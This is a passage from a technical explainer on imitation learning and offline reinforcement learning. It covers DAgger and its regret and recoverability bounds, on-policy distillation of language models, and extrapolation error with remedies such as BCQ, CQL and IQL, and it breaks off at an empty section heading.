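DAgger trains on a dataset that keeps changing because of the learner's own behavior, so the usual i.i.d. guarantees do not apply. Ross and colleagues used a theory that does not need them, called online learning. In each round, an algorithm commits to a policy and only then finds out the loss function that will score it. The loss functions can change in any way from round to round, even if an adversary picks them. The algorithm's regret is its average loss over N rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret γ_N goes to zero as N grows:

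(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N.

Ross and colleagues define ℓᵢ(π) as the imitation loss of a policy π, averaged over the states that policy πᵢ visits. So ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is a policy's loss on its own states, which is what an acting learner needs to minimize. ε_N is the loss of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. By the inequality, the policies' losses on their own states average at most ε_N + γ_N. The smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average, so at least one of the policies has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

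Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over all past rounds, a strategy called follow-the-leader. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, the average regret of follow-the-leader after N rounds shrinks roughly as 1/N. About T rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, are then enough to bring the regret down to 1/T per step, which adds up to a constant over an episode of T steps. This count assumes unlimited driving in each round. When the number of episodes is limited, the basic analysis requires on the order of T² episodes in total, though Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis would require only about T.

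The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. If no single policy in the class can copy the expert on all the states collected, including the strange ones from early rounds, ε_N stays large however many rounds follow. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) also points out that ε_N measures imitation error on the states visited during training, not on the trajectories each candidate policy would produce. Because each retraining treats the collected states as fixed, DAgger improves the learner's choices in those states but doesn't steer it towards states where imitation is easier. The convexity condition also fails for neural networks, so the theorem motivates using DAgger with them but doesn't guarantee its performance.

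### Recoverability and the uTε bound

A low rate of disagreement with the expert does not yet mean a low cost, because one disagreement can be harmless and another fatal. The recoverability parameter u measures the difference. It is the largest increase in expected total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the learner itself visits, then

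J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

To prove this, imagine a shared drive in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest, and let J_t be its expected cost. J₀ is the cost of the expert driving alone, and J_T that of the learner driving alone. The difference between them is a sum of small changes:

J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ_t (J_t − J_{t−1}).

The drives behind J_t and J_{t−1} differ only in who chooses the action at step t. In both, the learner drives before that step and the expert drives after it. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action at step t, the cost doesn't change. If they would choose differently, it rises by at most u. If they disagree at step t with probability ε_t, each term is at most u × ε_t, and the terms add up to at most uTε.

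In the T²ε bound for cloning, ε is measured on the expert's states, so the proof has to allow for the maximum loss at every step after the first mistake. Here ε is measured on the learner's states, so it already includes the later mistakes. Each mistake is counted once, at the step where it happens, and adds at most u to the total loss.

The bound is close to exact on the two-state road. The only wrong action is to stay at the edge for another step, after which the expert would still need two more decisions on average to return. One mistake therefore adds about one step near the edge, so u is about 1. The learner disagrees with the expert in 15% of its own states, so over 1,000 decisions the bound is 150 extra steps near the edge. The actual number is about 144, while the T²ε bound was 17,600.

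The bound does not improve when u is of order T, as on the ridge. A walker who falls incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, even if the expert takes over. A fall at the start gives a total cost of T, so u = T and the bound becomes T²ε again. Asking the expert what to do at the bottom of the ravine does not help, because no action there changes the cost.

Most tasks lie in between. Ross and colleagues show that u stays constant as T grows if, after a mistake, the expert soon returns to the states it would have visited anyway. If the expert's driving halves the remaining effect of a mistake at every step, u is around 2 whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

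Recoverability also depends on what the expert can observe. In Kääriäinen's sequence task, every symbol should equal the first one. An expert that remembers the first symbol corrects a slip at the next step, so the slip produces one wrong symbol. An expert that only copies the previous symbol would repeat the error to the end, so the slip could produce up to T wrong symbols.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

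Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the learner steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner chose a steering angle five times a second, using a linear function of the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

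Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With SMILe, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which let it simulate the consequences of each move. The learner chose which of four buttons to press based on a description of the objects around Mario. Cloning again stopped improving as the expert data grew. When the cloned learner played, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of Mario right next to an obstacle, and the cloned learner never learned to get unstuck. Learners trained with the interactive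 methods encountered this situation in training and eventually learned to jump.

Mario traveled farthest when trained with DAgger, covering about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Halving the expert's share of the actions every round gave 3,030 units, slightly more than the 2,980 reached when the expert chose the actions only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that the early data otherwise contained too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. But learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only a tenth per round, and the expert was still choosing about 14% of the actions in the last of the 20 rounds.

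The reading task used about 6,600 handwritten words. The program identified the letters from left to right, using its guess for each letter as a clue to the next.

| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the previous letter as a clue, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the program's own guess as the clue | 85.5% |

The gain is modest, probably because the program's behavior affects little of its input. Each letter comes with 128 pixel values and 26 values for the previous guess, and only the 26 can shift. Ross and colleagues give the same reason for why SEARN, a rival method, did about as well as DAgger here when it replaced its policy completely in every round. The same setting was unstable in Mario.

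The learners in all three tasks were linear and almost certainly could not represent their experts exactly. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can represent the expert when they argue that interaction cannot improve on cloning in the worst case, so these experiments do not contradict their argument. The experiments show that interaction can help a lot when the learner is much simpler than the expert.

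### Cheaper corrections

DAgger's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. In the kart game, 20 rounds at five labels a second come to just over an hour of steering. Labeling is also awkward for people, who must give the right steering for a car that does not respond to them. And the learner has to drive badly for its mistakes to become data. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that attempts with a real robot take time, equipment, energy and often people to supervise and reset it. A failure can also break something or leave the robot where its plan no longer works.

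In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the learner drives until a person judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The program records the person's actions only while they are in control. The labels are more natural, and the person can prevent a crash. But the states just before a takeover get no labels, and the person's judgment helps decide which states enter the dataset. The no-regret argument no longer applies directly because it needs labels on the learner's own distribution of states.

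Another option is to keep the expert in control throughout and add noise to its commands, as Zhang and colleagues do for unstable systems. DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017, tunes this noise to resemble the learner's own errors. The learner never has to act during data collection, but the noise is only a guess at where the learner will go wrong. For example, noise would probably not have put Mario next to an obstacle as often as the cloned policy did.

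AggreVaTe, by Ross and Bagnell, changes what the learner asks for. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert as equally bad, so a learner that cannot match the expert everywhere may fix ten harmless disagreements and leave a fatal one. AggreVaTe instead uses the expert's cost-to-go, Q*(s, a), which is the expected remaining cost if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert then takes over. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, give the loss for each round as the average of Q*(s, a) over the states that the current policy reaches and the actions that a candidate policy would take there. Under convexity conditions, after N rounds, some policy satisfies

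cost of learner ≤ cost of expert − g + O(ln N/N).

The term g is the amount by which the best policy in the class would improve on the expert's choices, judged by the expert's cost-to-go. It is never negative if the class contains the expert. For example, if the expert tends to brake too early, its cost-to-go may be lower for braking later, and the learner can end up better than the expert. DAgger cannot make this improvement because it only copies the expert's actions.

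Unless the expert can compute the cost-to-go, the learner has to take the action and let the expert finish the episode to get one noisy estimate. Sun and colleagues adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks by taking gradient steps on its loss, without storing data from earlier rounds. In simulated robot control and a grammar-parsing task, the resulting policies matched their experts and sometimes surpassed imperfect ones. The convergence guarantee does not cover neural networks.

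Corrections are easiest to get when the expert is a program that can label any situation on request, like the planner in Mario or the experts in Song and colleagues' robot simulations.

### Exposure bias in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the prompt plus the tokens already written, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the length of the response, L. The environment only appends each new token to the state.

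In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of a larger one, the teacher. In the off-policy version, the student learns to predict each next token of the teacher's responses, given the teacher's text up to that point. When the student writes on its own, it has to continue from its own text instead. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Ross and colleagues' handwriting program had the same problem when its training always supplied the correct previous letter.

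Off-policy distillation is behavioral cloning, so the T²ε bound becomes L²ε, where ε is the fraction of tokens in the teacher's text on which the student disagrees with the teacher. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this correspondence explicit for models that fill in masked text in several steps. It also proves that, even with only two steps, a student can match its teacher perfectly on every state seen in training and still produce text that almost never resembles the data.

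For long responses, the bound is usually too loose to predict anything. With ε = 0.001 and L = 3,200, it allows 10,240 wrong tokens in a response of 3,200. A student can also depart from the teacher's text without making an error, since two responses from the same teacher will differ too. How much exposure bias matters therefore depends on how often a departure does lasting damage. Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee would limit the problem if the student could represent the teacher, but a much smaller student usually cannot.

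Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, measured the damage in models compressed to fewer than three bits per parameter. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model, at two levels of compression, to match a full-precision teacher on fixed text. The compressed models kept less of the original performance on tasks that require longer answers:

| Task | Tokens the original model writes | Share of its performance kept |
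|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given answers | None | 86% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | About 130 | 56% |
| MBPP, short programs | About 130 | 59% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | About 410 | 27% |
| AMC23, competition mathematics | About 3,200 | 16% |

Longer tasks are also harder, so the table does not isolate exposure bias. The way the models failed is more direct evidence of it. On MATH-500, the smallest model ended 70% of its answers in a repeating loop, compared with 12% for the original, and reached the length limit in 95% of answers, compared with 27%. It behaved much like the original for the first few dozen tokens, and the difference grew as it continued from its own text.

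### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is DAgger with a teacher model as the expert. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report by an AI company, cites DAgger as an inspiration and describes a simple version. The student writes a response. The teacher then processes the response and computes how likely it would have been to write each token after the same preceding text. The score of a token is

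log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far).

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The negative of this score, averaged over the student's own responses, is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero only if the student's probabilities match the teacher's in every context the student reaches.

In one of the company's examples, a puzzle asks how many whole ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the final wrong answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it. Scoring only the answer would not have shown where the reasoning went wrong.

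In on-policy distillation, a teacher model can supply probabilities for every possible token, whereas DAgger's expert names one action. DAgger also keeps its old data, while on-policy distillation usually throws it away after each update. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that scoring an old response again updates its labels but not its states, since the current student might no longer write that text.

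The choice of divergence matters because a small student can't copy everything the teacher does. Song and Zheng explain that forward KL, the usual loss for fixed text, pushes the student to cover all the options the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL penalizes the student for options the teacher gives low probability, so the student may learn only one of several good ways to answer. If training scores only the tokens the student generated, it can also discourage a bad token without showing which token would have been better.

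The simple version also ignores each token's effect on later states. Like DAgger, it improves the student's choices in text the student produced, but it doesn't reward a token for leading to easier text later. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why developers accept this in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. An exact gradient credits each token with all the later scores, and the worst-case variance of that estimate grows as L⁴, compared with L² for the simple version. In a toy experiment, giving more weight to later scores made training noisier and less stable. Thinking Machines Lab also tried including later scores and found no improvement.

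### Gains from on-policy distillation

The best-known figures come from the Qwen3 Technical Report, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces them. The report compares two ways to improve a model already trained by off-policy distillation, testing on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
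| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, partly because it gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. AIME also has only 30 problems, so the gap between the last two rows is about two problems.

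Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts to raise a model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%. It estimates that off-policy distillation would have needed 9 times as much computation if the teacher's responses already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them first. The lab extrapolated the off-policy results to 2 million prompts from a trend that ended at 400,000, and did not run the larger experiment.

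Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing on-policy training of compressed models with further training on fixed text, using the same data sources and number of training steps. On-policy training improved performance substantially more. Across four models and two levels of compression, it raised the share of original performance kept from 35% to 70% on MATH-500, and from 66% to 91% on a coding test. In the smallest model, the share of answers with loops fell from 70% to 17%, close to the original model's 12%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%. But the on-policy stage also rewarded correct final answers, so the teacher's corrections may not account for the whole gain.

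Developers have adopted on-policy distillation quickly. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or a close variant. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers that scored its own responses, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

On-policy data may also help a model keep what it has already learned. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the company's internal documents, and such training tends to erode a model's conversational skills. Mixing in chat responses the model had written beforehand preserved those skills better than mixing in responses from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family.

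### When the teacher cannot recover

The uTε bound assumes that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and Song and Zheng stress that whether this holds for language models is an open question. A teacher model has learned to continue text, including bad text, so it can resemble the expert in Kääriäinen's task, which copies the previous symbol.

Fu and colleagues found this in practice. In one example, the student fell into a repetition loop, and the teacher gave the repeated tokens high probability because repetition is the most likely continuation of a loop, so the scores did little to discourage it. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the behavior is likely under the teacher. This is true for a whole response, where entering the loop would carry a heavy penalty. But when each token is scored separately, that penalty doesn't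 affect the scores of the hundreds of tokens that follow, and those tokens can score well.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes close to measuring recoverability. The student wrote the beginning of an answer and the teacher finished it. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer, and its accuracy quickly fell towards the student's own. This setup matches the shared drives in the proof of the uTε bound, where the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. A steep early fall in accuracy means that the mistakes that are hard to recover from come early.

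Training results support this. Scoring only the first 30% of each response taught the student about as much as scoring all of it, while scoring only the last 30% taught it almost nothing. The student had 0.6 billion parameters and the teacher had 4 billion, and a teacher closer to its student might stay useful further into the response. Giving early tokens more weight raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2025 by 6.9 points after 10 training steps but by only 1.7 points at the end of training, so the weighting seems to help mostly by speeding up learning.

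Incompatible vocabularies cause other failures. Two models may split the same word into different tokens, and the teacher then penalizes the student for an unfamiliar split even if the text is right. In Fu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the student averaged 28.2% before training and 36.4% after on-policy distillation, while the teacher averaged 56.0%. Ignoring the mismatched tokens raised the student's average to 40.7%. Comparing the two models on the teacher's several most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student wrote, gave 41.7%.

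Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's weakness on student text "reversed exposure bias". In on-policy distillation, the teacher meets unfamiliar text during training, much as the student does at test time after off-policy distillation. In their method, the student writes while the teacher monitors the probability of each reasoning step. When that probability falls below a threshold, the program goes back to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. The training example includes the student's mistake followed by the teacher's correction, so the student sees how to recover. This improved scores by about 3% on average. The method resembles HG-DAgger, with the teacher model deciding when to take over.

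### When fixed data can compete

In theory, interaction should help a language model for two main reasons. The student may be unable to represent the teacher, and the teacher makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that observes a noisy expert but is meant to match the clean one. Suppose the noisy expert errs on 1% of tokens and each error leads to a state the clean expert would never reach. Only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-token demonstrations would then stay on the right path to the end, so a fixed dataset would hardly cover the later steps. An interactive learner can follow the right path itself and ask for advice at any point. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a proof that, when the learner knows how the expert is corrupted, the difference between the two approaches can be exponential in the horizon.

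Exposure bias can also be reduced without on-policy data. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, reduced it using only text written by the teacher. They compared training on the single token the teacher wrote (a hard label) with training on the teacher's probabilities for all tokens (soft labels). Soft labels contain more information, but a mixture of the two worked better than soft labels alone. The mixture made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but more than made up for this by improving the match on the student's own text.

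Their explanation is a local version of recoverability. At some points in a response, called bridges, one wrong token, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, ruins what follows. At others, called gardens, many tokens would do, such as "great" or "excellent". Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on one safe token, which helps on bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens. Across seven pairs of teacher and student, methods that mixed hard and soft labels beat on-policy baselines in reasoning and coding, and cut training cost by a factor of 9.7. The students they describe had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

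*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also relied mostly on fixed data. The student and teacher came from different model families with different vocabularies, which rules out a direct token-by-token comparison. The 4-billion-parameter student trained on 448,000 teacher responses and scored 88.5% on AIME 2024. In a short final stage, the student wrote responses, and the teacher completed them from random cutoff points. Only completions that passed a quality check went into training. This stage brought a further gain with little extra data, and it needed only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

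Most on-policy methods also depend on fixed data. Thinking Machines Lab began each of its mathematics runs with a model already trained on 400,000 prompts with fixed responses, because reverse KL mostly shifts probability among tokens that the student already produces and rarely introduces new ones. Chen and colleagues also had to train on fixed text first. Before that training, nearly all their compressed models scored zero on every task that required writing, so a teacher had nothing in their responses to build on.

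## Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

DAgger and on-policy distillation need an expert who can give the right action in any new state, but for much recorded behavior no such expert is available. A taxi company may have years of driving logs and no way to ask what the drivers should have done instead. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a log, using the recorded rewards.

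Offline reinforcement learning usually aims to do better than whoever produced the log, which means choosing some actions that they seldom or never took. Value estimates for those actions can be badly wrong, and the errors can spread to states that the log covers well.

### Q-values and bootstrapping

The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

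One way to estimate a Q-value is to average the returns that followed the action in the log. But those returns also reflect the logged driver's later mistakes. Most methods instead use the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward r and everything after it:

Q^π(s, a) = expected value of r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state. Q-learning applies this to the best policy. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′), it moves Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target

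r + γ × (maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. The estimate inside the target usually comes from a slightly older copy of the network, so that the target doesn't change with every update. When actions are continuous, finding the maximum exactly is impractical, so a second network, the actor, learns to output the action to which the Q-network, or critic, assigns the highest value.

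Bootstrapping lets a learner combine pieces of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose that in one recorded drive, the driver goes from home to a junction and then gets lost, while another drive starts elsewhere and passes through the junction on the way to the office. Q-learning gives the junction a high value because of the second drive, and that value enters the targets for the first. The learned policy can therefore go from home to the office, even though neither drive covers the whole trip.

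Only the recorded steps are fixed. The labels depend on the network's current estimates and change as it learns, so an offline learner's training still depends on its own parameters even though it never acts.

### How one wrong guess spreads

In the driving example, no logged driver took the bend at full speed, so training never compares the Q-value of that action with an outcome. The network still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from other states and actions. When a recorded step ends at the bend, its target uses the maximum Q-value over all actions there, including full speed.

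If this guess is too low, it does not affect the maximum. If it is too high and exceeds the estimates for the other actions, it becomes the maximum, and the target for the state before the bend is also too high. The dataset covers that state well, so the network fits the wrong target accurately. In later updates, the error spreads to the state before that one, and so on.

The maximum turns even unbiased guesses into a bias. Suppose that ten actions are all worth the same, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the ten estimates is right on average, but the largest is too high by about 1.54. If this happens at every state, the bias b in the estimates settles where

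b = γ × (b + 1.54), so b = 1.54γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, b is about 152. A driver who receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 100, so the bias is larger than any possible return. It grows gradually, to about 15 after 10 rounds of updates and 97 after 100. With γ = 0.9, it would settle near 14.

In practice, actions differ in value and the errors for similar actions are correlated, and both facts reduce the bias. More data would also shrink the errors if the log covered all ten actions, but more data from the same drivers does not help with an action they never take.

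With a neural network, the growth may not level off, because the same parameters produce the estimate and the target. Suppose that raising the estimate for a recorded action by 1 also raises the guess for the missing action in the next state by 1.05. The target then rises by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and the estimates grow by about 4% per round without limit.

*Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) showed such a failure with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Trained only on recordings of an expert controlling the running robot HalfCheetah, SAC never learned to run well, and its Q-values diverged in some trials. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 steps did not fix the problem, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

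### Three sources of error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and traced it to three sources. The first is absent data, as when the dataset has no examples of taking the bend at full speed.

The second is model bias, which arises when the log misrepresents how the world responds to an action. If the log of the two-state road contains a particular action in the center only five times, there is a 95% chance that none of the five includes a gust, in which case the learner will value the action as if gusts never happened.

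The third is training mismatch. The network minimizes its average error over the log, so it is most accurate for the actions that the logged policy took often. The learned policy may prefer actions that are rare in the log. Giving rare actions more weight helps only if the log contains them.

Fujimoto and colleagues also derived an exact formula for problems small enough to store every Q-value in a table. Let p be the true probability of each next state, p_B its frequency in the log, and Q_B the Q-value computed from the log. The error ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Q_B(s, a) satisfies

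ε(s, a) = Σ over s′ of [p(s′ | s, a) − p_B(s′ | s, a)] × [r + γ Q_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ × Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × ε(s′, π(s′)).

The first sum is the error that arises at this step. It is large when the distribution of next states in the log differs from the true one and those states have large values. The second sum is the error carried back from later states, discounted by γ.

The same formula covers actions missing from the log. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a log finds the best policy for a hypothetical environment, in which any unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table. If the log contains no example of full speed at the bend and the table starts with a high value for it, the learner keeps that high estimate however long it trains.

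If the environment is deterministic, recording an action once in a given state is enough to make the first sum zero for that state and action. A policy that takes only actions recorded in the states it visits then has no extrapolation error. In a random environment, matching the true transition probabilities exactly may take infinitely many recordings.

### Tests on a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that can in principle learn from anyone's data, and did not let them act. Each agent learned from one of three logs:

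- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps of its own training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
- **Concurrent:** the growing experience of another DDPG agent, which trained on the same data at the same time.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from a fully trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data in all three tests. Its value estimates were unstable even with the varied data in the final buffer. With expert data, the agent soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Behavioral cloning would have worked better there, since the data contained only good actions.

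The concurrent test is the most surprising because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Value estimates were stable for the agent that acted but diverged for the one that did not, and the acting agent performed much better in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the agents' initial policies was enough for extrapolation error to cause this gap.

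### How acting corrects overestimates

An online learner with the same wrong estimate of full speed would try it at the bend. The car would leave the road, the learner would record a low reward, and the next update would lower the estimate. If the learner then overestimated another action, it would try that one next. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can be useful online, because they lead the agent to explore actions it knows little about. An offline learner also prefers full speed, but it never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

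Self-induced distribution shift helps correct extrapolation error. An online learner frequently visits the states and actions it overrates, so it collects new data where its errors are largest. This makes its value estimates more stable than those of a learner with a fixed dataset.

This correction works only on overestimates, since a learner that wrongly considers an action bad may never try it again. It can also cause damage, because the car has to leave the road at least once. Fujimoto and colleagues add that a network may later forget what it learned from such experience. An online learner that trains on stored experience can also choose actions that the stored data barely cover. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, treat extrapolation error as a problem for such learners too.

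### Staying close to the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy close to the logged data. With a table of Q-values, BCQ differs from ordinary Q-learning only in that the maximum in the target covers just the actions recorded in the next state. If the environment is deterministic and the log consists of complete episodes, this version finds the best policy that the recorded steps allow. From any state in the log, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data.

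With continuous actions, the same state rarely occurs twice, so BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions similar to those in the log. The model generates n actions, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is close to behavioral cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, and the risk of extrapolation error rises.

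BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data in all the tests above, and in another with 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Cloning did slightly better than BCQ only when the data came from an expert with no random actions or added noise.

However, BCQ cannot discover a good action that nobody recorded, and it may also underuse good actions that are rare in the log. Kumar gives an example in which an agent has to walk along a line to a goal, but the logged policy steps the wrong way 90% of the time at each point along the way. A learner that has to match the logged probabilities will mostly walk the wrong way too, and its chance of reaching the goal tends to zero as the line gets longer. Kumar and colleagues at Berkeley therefore proposed BEAR, a method with a looser rule that lets the policy put any probability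 on an action as long as the logged policy took it reasonably often. In this example, BEAR's rule allows the learner to step the right way every time.

Even this rule can be too strict. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) note in *Offline Learning for Planning* that BCQ and BEAR can do worse than ordinary deep Q-learning when the log comes from a random policy. A large random log covers most actions, so there is little extrapolation error to prevent, and the constraint mostly limits improvement.

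### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Another approach is to let the policy choose any action but lower the Q-values of actions that are rare in the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the logged actions).

The first average lowers the values of actions that the learner currently favors, and the second raises the values of actions in the log. If the Q-values are stored in a table, each update gives

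Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s)/π_log(a | s) − 1),

where π_log is the logged policy. Suppose that the learned policy takes the bend at full speed half the time, but the logged drivers did so only 5% of the time. The ratio is 10, so the estimate for full speed falls by 9α. The estimate for moderate speed, which the drivers chose the other 95% of the time, rises by about 0.5α. Averaged over the learned policy's own choices, the value of the state falls by about 4.3α. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is at most its true value, although individual Q-values can still be too high. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

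"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared predicted and actual returns for policies trained on a Hopper log from a partly trained agent. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) underestimated the return by about 7, and BEAR overestimated it by about 4. A common safeguard, which trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, overestimated it by 26 trillion, and by 885,000 even with 20 networks. Runaway feedback between the estimates and their training targets would explain errors of this size, which are too large to come only from taking the maximum over a few noisy estimates.

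Their scores on HalfCheetah show how much the type of log matters. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to expert behavior.

| Source of the log | SAC, no safeguard | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Partly trained policy | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Random policy and expert, mixed | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

SAC does better with random data than with expert data because random data cover more actions. Cloning does better with expert data. CQL does reasonably well with all four logs, and its advantage over cloning is largest on the mixed log, where the learner has to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

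Pessimism can penalize good actions because they are rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on mixed logs fall as the share of random data rises. The penalty formula may explain this. When most of the log is random, the expert's actions make up a small share of it, so a policy that prefers them has a high ratio of policy to data probability and a large penalty.

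### Learning only from recorded actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents a method that avoids evaluating unseen actions altogether. A simple way to do this is to compute the target from the value of the recorded next action instead of the maximum over all actions. But the learner then estimates the value of the logged behavior, mistakes included, and can improve on it only a little.

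Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a second network, V(s), to estimate a value between the average and the maximum of the Q-values of the actions recorded in each state. The loss is a squared error with weight τ when the Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ when it is below. The value that minimizes this loss is called an expectile. The Q-network then trains towards r + γ V(s′), which contains no unseen action.

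If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V(s) is 5, the average, with τ = 0.5 and 9 with τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action, and Kostrikov and colleagues prove that IQL then learns the best values that the log supports. But if only 1% of the actions are worth 10, V(s) is 0.8 with τ = 0.9 and 5 even with τ = 0.99. IQL therefore needs a τ very close to 1 to learn the value of good but rare actions, which makes the training problem harder.

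To get a policy, IQL clones the recorded actions and gives more weight to those whose Q-value is well above V(s). This step also uses only recorded actions, so the policy stays close to the log.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested stitching with a simulated four-legged robot in six mazes. The logs for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes. Out of a possible 600 points, IQL scored 378, CQL 304 and cloning 100. A method that learns the values of the logged behavior and makes a single improvement to it scored 125. On nine running and hopping tasks, where many of the logs contain near-optimal episodes, cloning only the best 10% of episodes scored 666, close to IQL's 692. Value learning matters most when no single episode shows how to do the whole task.

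None of these methods can make up for information missing from the log. For instance, the exponential lower bounds for cloning with continuous actions also apply to offline reinforcement learning from expert data alone.

### Long tasks in 2026

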